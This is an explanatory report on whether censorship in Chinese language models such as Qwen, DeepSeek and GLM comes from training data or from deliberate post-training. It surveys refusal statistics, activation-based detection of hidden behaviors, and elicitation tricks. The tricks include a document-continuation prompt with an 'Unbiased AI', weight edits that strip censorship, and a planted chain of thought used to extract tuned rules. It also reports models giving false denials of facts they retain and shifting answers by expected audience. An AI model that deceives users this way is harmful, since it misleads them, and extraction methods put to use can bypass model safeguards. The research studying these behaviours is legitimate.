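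Sheehan's judgment has therefore held up so far, although the draft would give officials a specific point to stop a release. The ministry says it is concerned about security risks such as AI that writes malicious code, and none of the reported thresholds depends on how a model answers political questions. ChinaFile found no clear sign that the Chinese government worries about how easily outsiders can remove the censorship from open-weight models.

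## Does the censorship come from training data or from deliberate tuning?

In Yang's January 2025 article, Kevin Xu attributed the censorship to tuning. He said Chinese models are trained on much the same internet text as other models. If so, a Chinese base model has already learned a lot about Tiananmen Square, and the company must use post-training to stop it from repeating that information.

Later research mostly supports Kevin Xu on refusals and flat denials, but less so on slant, because training data alone can make even an American model friendlier to Beijing.

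### Pan and Xu's comparison

WIRED's "Made in China" newsletter returned to the question on 26 February 2026. The research it covered included *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a new study by the political scientists Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked nearly every model the questions in 100 separate conversations, so their results depend far less on chance than WIRED's, which came from a handful of prompts.

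When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No GPT or Llama model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models.

To check whether Chinese models are just weaker, or more cautious about everything, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that users can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so general weakness can't explain most of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation driving the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and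 Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

These models are now old, as seven of the nine date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025. In October 2026 a company called Interpretic AI put the same questions in Chinese to a recent Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B, as anoni.net reports in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). A language model acting as judge found censorship in 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to four. A small edit can't add much knowledge, so the original model could probably have said far more. But Interpretic publishes the edited model, so it has an interest in a dramatic result. It also didn't name the judge, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November.

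### What the gap between languages can show

Pan and Xu argue for deliberate tuning by comparing refusals in Chinese and English. China has censored its internet for decades, so Chinese text about a banned protest is scarce or follows the official line, while English text is easier to find. If training text alone caused the refusals, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, and GPT, which has also learned from Chinese text, should refuse often in Chinese too.

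Pan and Xu found that models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English (they didn't ask Ernie Bot in English). But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Much of that gap must therefore come from something Chinese companies do that affects both languages.

A company can also censor a model deliberately by removing sensitive text from its training data, in English as well as Chinese, and the 2025 standard requires this kind of filtering. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese internet regulator, which reported that during a 2025 campaign the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. These changes came too late to affect the 2023 model in their study, but they show that gaps in training data can be deliberate.

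Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs, so their refusal rates may combine censorship by application-level filters with censorship in the models themselves. Their software also counted short replies containing phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, which could include a few cases of real ignorance. Pan and Xu caution that their observational study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

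A large gap between languages wouldn't rule out tuning either. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, so its weights clearly contained the facts. But in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, and ordinary web text contains few refusals for a model to imitate. The developer may have tuned the model harder in Chinese, or a filter may have worked mainly in that language.

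### Before and after post-training

A more direct test compares one model before and after post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) does this with the base version of Qwen2.5 and the version that Alibaba trained to follow instructions. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The researchers trained the base version to reproduce the other version's activations on harmless text, then compared the two on many subjects.

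The match extended to all prompts except politically sensitive ones about China, where the two versions of Qwen stayed far apart. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2, the China prompts didn't stand out. Both versions of Qwen had the same pre-training, so the difference most likely arose in post-training. This is better evidence than any comparison between companies, whose models differ in many ways at once. But it shows only that the two versions process these prompts differently, not what either one answers.

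The researchers don't call the change deliberate, because their method can't distinguish an intended change from a side effect. But an accident seems unlikely for a company that has to pass political tests before it launches a chatbot. Post-training is also the practical stage for such a change, because a company can adjust to a new rule without rebuilding the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that post-training takes substantially less computing power than pre-training.

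### A lie, an invention or missing data

The Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. When Pan and Xu asked about him, one Chinese model answered that he was "a Japanese scientist" known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology and international politics.

The company might have trained the model to hide who Liu was. Or the training text might have contained so little about him that the model guessed, as language models often do with obscure people. Or post-training might have suppressed the true answer without supplying another, so the model produced something at random. The user sees the same sentence in each case. Pan and Xu count such answers as a sign of censorship but acknowledge that some may be ordinary errors from sparse data. This one looks more like an invention than a planned lie, because calling Liu Japanese does not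 promote Beijing's official line that he was a criminal.

When a chatbot refuses to answer, the user can at least tell that something is missing. Reporters Without Borders reports in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that three Chinese chatbots gave it only refusals and no information about Liu.

Asking the same question many times can help separate these cases. If the right answer sometimes appears, the facts are in the weights. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 censored topics and collected ten answers to each. The models often gave false answers about subjects like Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally gave correct ones. The researchers had picked questions that Qwen3 answered badly, so the results don't show how often it gives false answers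 in general.

They also tried ways of getting more true answers. One of the most reliable was to drop the chat format and give the model a plain document to continue, in which a censored "Chinese AI" had already replied and an "Unbiased AI" was about to. The model then filled in many facts it usually left out, though no method removed all the false answers. Models learn to answer as a chatbot mainly in post-training, so censorship that weakens outside the chat format probably comes from post-training too.

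The researchers also showed the Qwen models their own answers and asked whether they were true. The models spotted the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. A model that had never learned the facts couldn't have done that.

CBS News's October 2026 report, *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, describes new research in which Qwen failed to acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. A summary of the article says Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". That is doubtful for at least Qwen3, because Casademunt and colleagues found that the model retains the information but usually doesn't produce it. The report also calls Qwen "programmed for censorship", which is more accurate, though a model's answers can't show what its makers intended.

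A false answer is much harder to spot if you don't know the true one. Khoi Tran and Arya Jakkli, who co-wrote the Casademunt paper, also had AI agents question Chinese models. An agent that already knew the facts could keep pressing until the model confirmed them. An agent that didn't know them did much worse, because it couldn't tell a false denial from real ignorance, or a true detail from an invented one. Most people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar event have the same problem.

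### Can Qwen describe its own instructions?

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, tried to extract the instructions from Qwen3. According to the project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), he asked the model about China's international reputation and wrote the beginning of its chain of thought for it. His text began "I need to remember my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and ended with the start of a numbered list.

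Qwen3 completed the list with five rules: keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements, avoid anything negative or critical, give specific examples, and answer in English. The list stayed the same when Colville repeated the test. When he replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3 wrote that its answer should be neutral and objective. He concluded that Alibaba had trained the model to deliver positive messages about China as well as to avoid sensitive subjects.

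The list is weaker evidence than it looks. The planted line already stated that there was fine-tuning about China and that it consisted of rules, and a language model will continue almost any text it is given. Qwen also answers in Chinese, so the rule about answering in English can't be a standing instruction, and the model must have made up at least that rule for this prompt. It could have made up the other rules too, based on what people have written about Chinese censorship.

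The comparison between countries is more useful because the same kind of opening produced positivity for China and neutrality elsewhere, which is a real difference in behavior, whatever caused it. Giving an American model the same line would be a good check. If it also wrote a list of pro-China rules, the Alibaba model's list would be weak evidence about Alibaba's training. Colville reports no such check, and he says the method is still being tested. R1's plan to underscore the Communist Party's leadership in WIRED's test is better evidence because nobody had written the beginning of the plan for it.

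The results of an earlier test by Colville are harder to attribute to censored Chinese training data. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* reports that he asked Qwen, in three languages, whether negative foreign opinion of China is a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the official line more closely. Colville (2025) suggests that the regulator and Alibaba see English speakers as a priority audience. A simpler possibility is that Alibaba did much more post-training in English than in Danish. One question is not enough to decide between these explanations.

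### The same request in different countries

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the September 2026 study of ten models, avoids asking models about themselves. Its researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. They then changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. These are the refusal rates in English:

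| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight models (one Llama, one Qwen) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

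Some of the refusals are hard to attribute to propaganda in the training data. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organize people in support of the government, but only 41.7% of requests to express an opinion against it. A model that had only learned from state media should refuse the critical requests more often. The pattern resembles that of China's social media censors, who tolerate a lot of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together, whichever side they are on.

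The language comparison is also evidence against censored Chinese text being the main cause. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected more often instead of refusing, but the gap was still smaller in Chinese when deflections were counted as refusals.

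The study can't separate the effects of training data from those of post-training, and it counts blocks by a company's own filters as refusals. The American models make the cause even harder to identify. They refused almost no requests about foreign or invented places but more than a fifth of those about China, although no Chinese law required them to.

*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), written for Fortune, covers tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote every one about Donald Trump. One refusal included a statement that criticizing leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. The tests suggest that ordinary safety training, combined with facts about foreign laws, can produce some political refusals that no government ordered. The Chinese models' much higher refusal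 rates still need another explanation.

### State media in the training data

The same Fortune article covers the best evidence that training data matters. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues studied how government-controlled news gets into models in several countries. For a case study of China's media, they identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, according to Osmonbekov. Claude and GPT models could complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated news at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, which suggests that this material was in their training data.

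To test the effect of state media, the researchers took a Llama 2 model trained on little or no Chinese state media and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news examples. It then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of any commercial model, because articles concentrated at the end of training may have more effect than the same articles scattered through a huge collection.

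The researchers couldn't retrain Claude or GPT, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. They found the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figures would be around 50%. Anthropic and OpenAI have no obvious reason to tune their models in Beijing's favor, so differences between the Chinese and English training text are the most likely cause. The tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, who co-wrote the study, later found that newer models complete state-media phrases at substantially higher rates.

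Chinese models learn from this text too, so some of their slant would probably exist without any political tuning. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) compared current models for the testing company Vals AI. Most of them, including American ones, gave more pro-China answers in simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Either a larger share of Chinese text in their training or tuning aimed at Chinese users could explain that.

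Ozerov also found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead, as the 2025 standard encourages. In *Guided Intelligence*, a qualitative study that gives no rates, Colville, Yang Mengli and colleagues report that DeepSeek models that developers had modified to stop refusing still gave answers shaped by official guidance.

Endorsements are harder to trace than refusals, because a model can learn to repeat an official position from either state media or post-training. Ozerov found that Chinese models generally gave less pro-China answers when told that a company in the United States was using them, so the same weights can produce a more critical answer when the expected audience changes.
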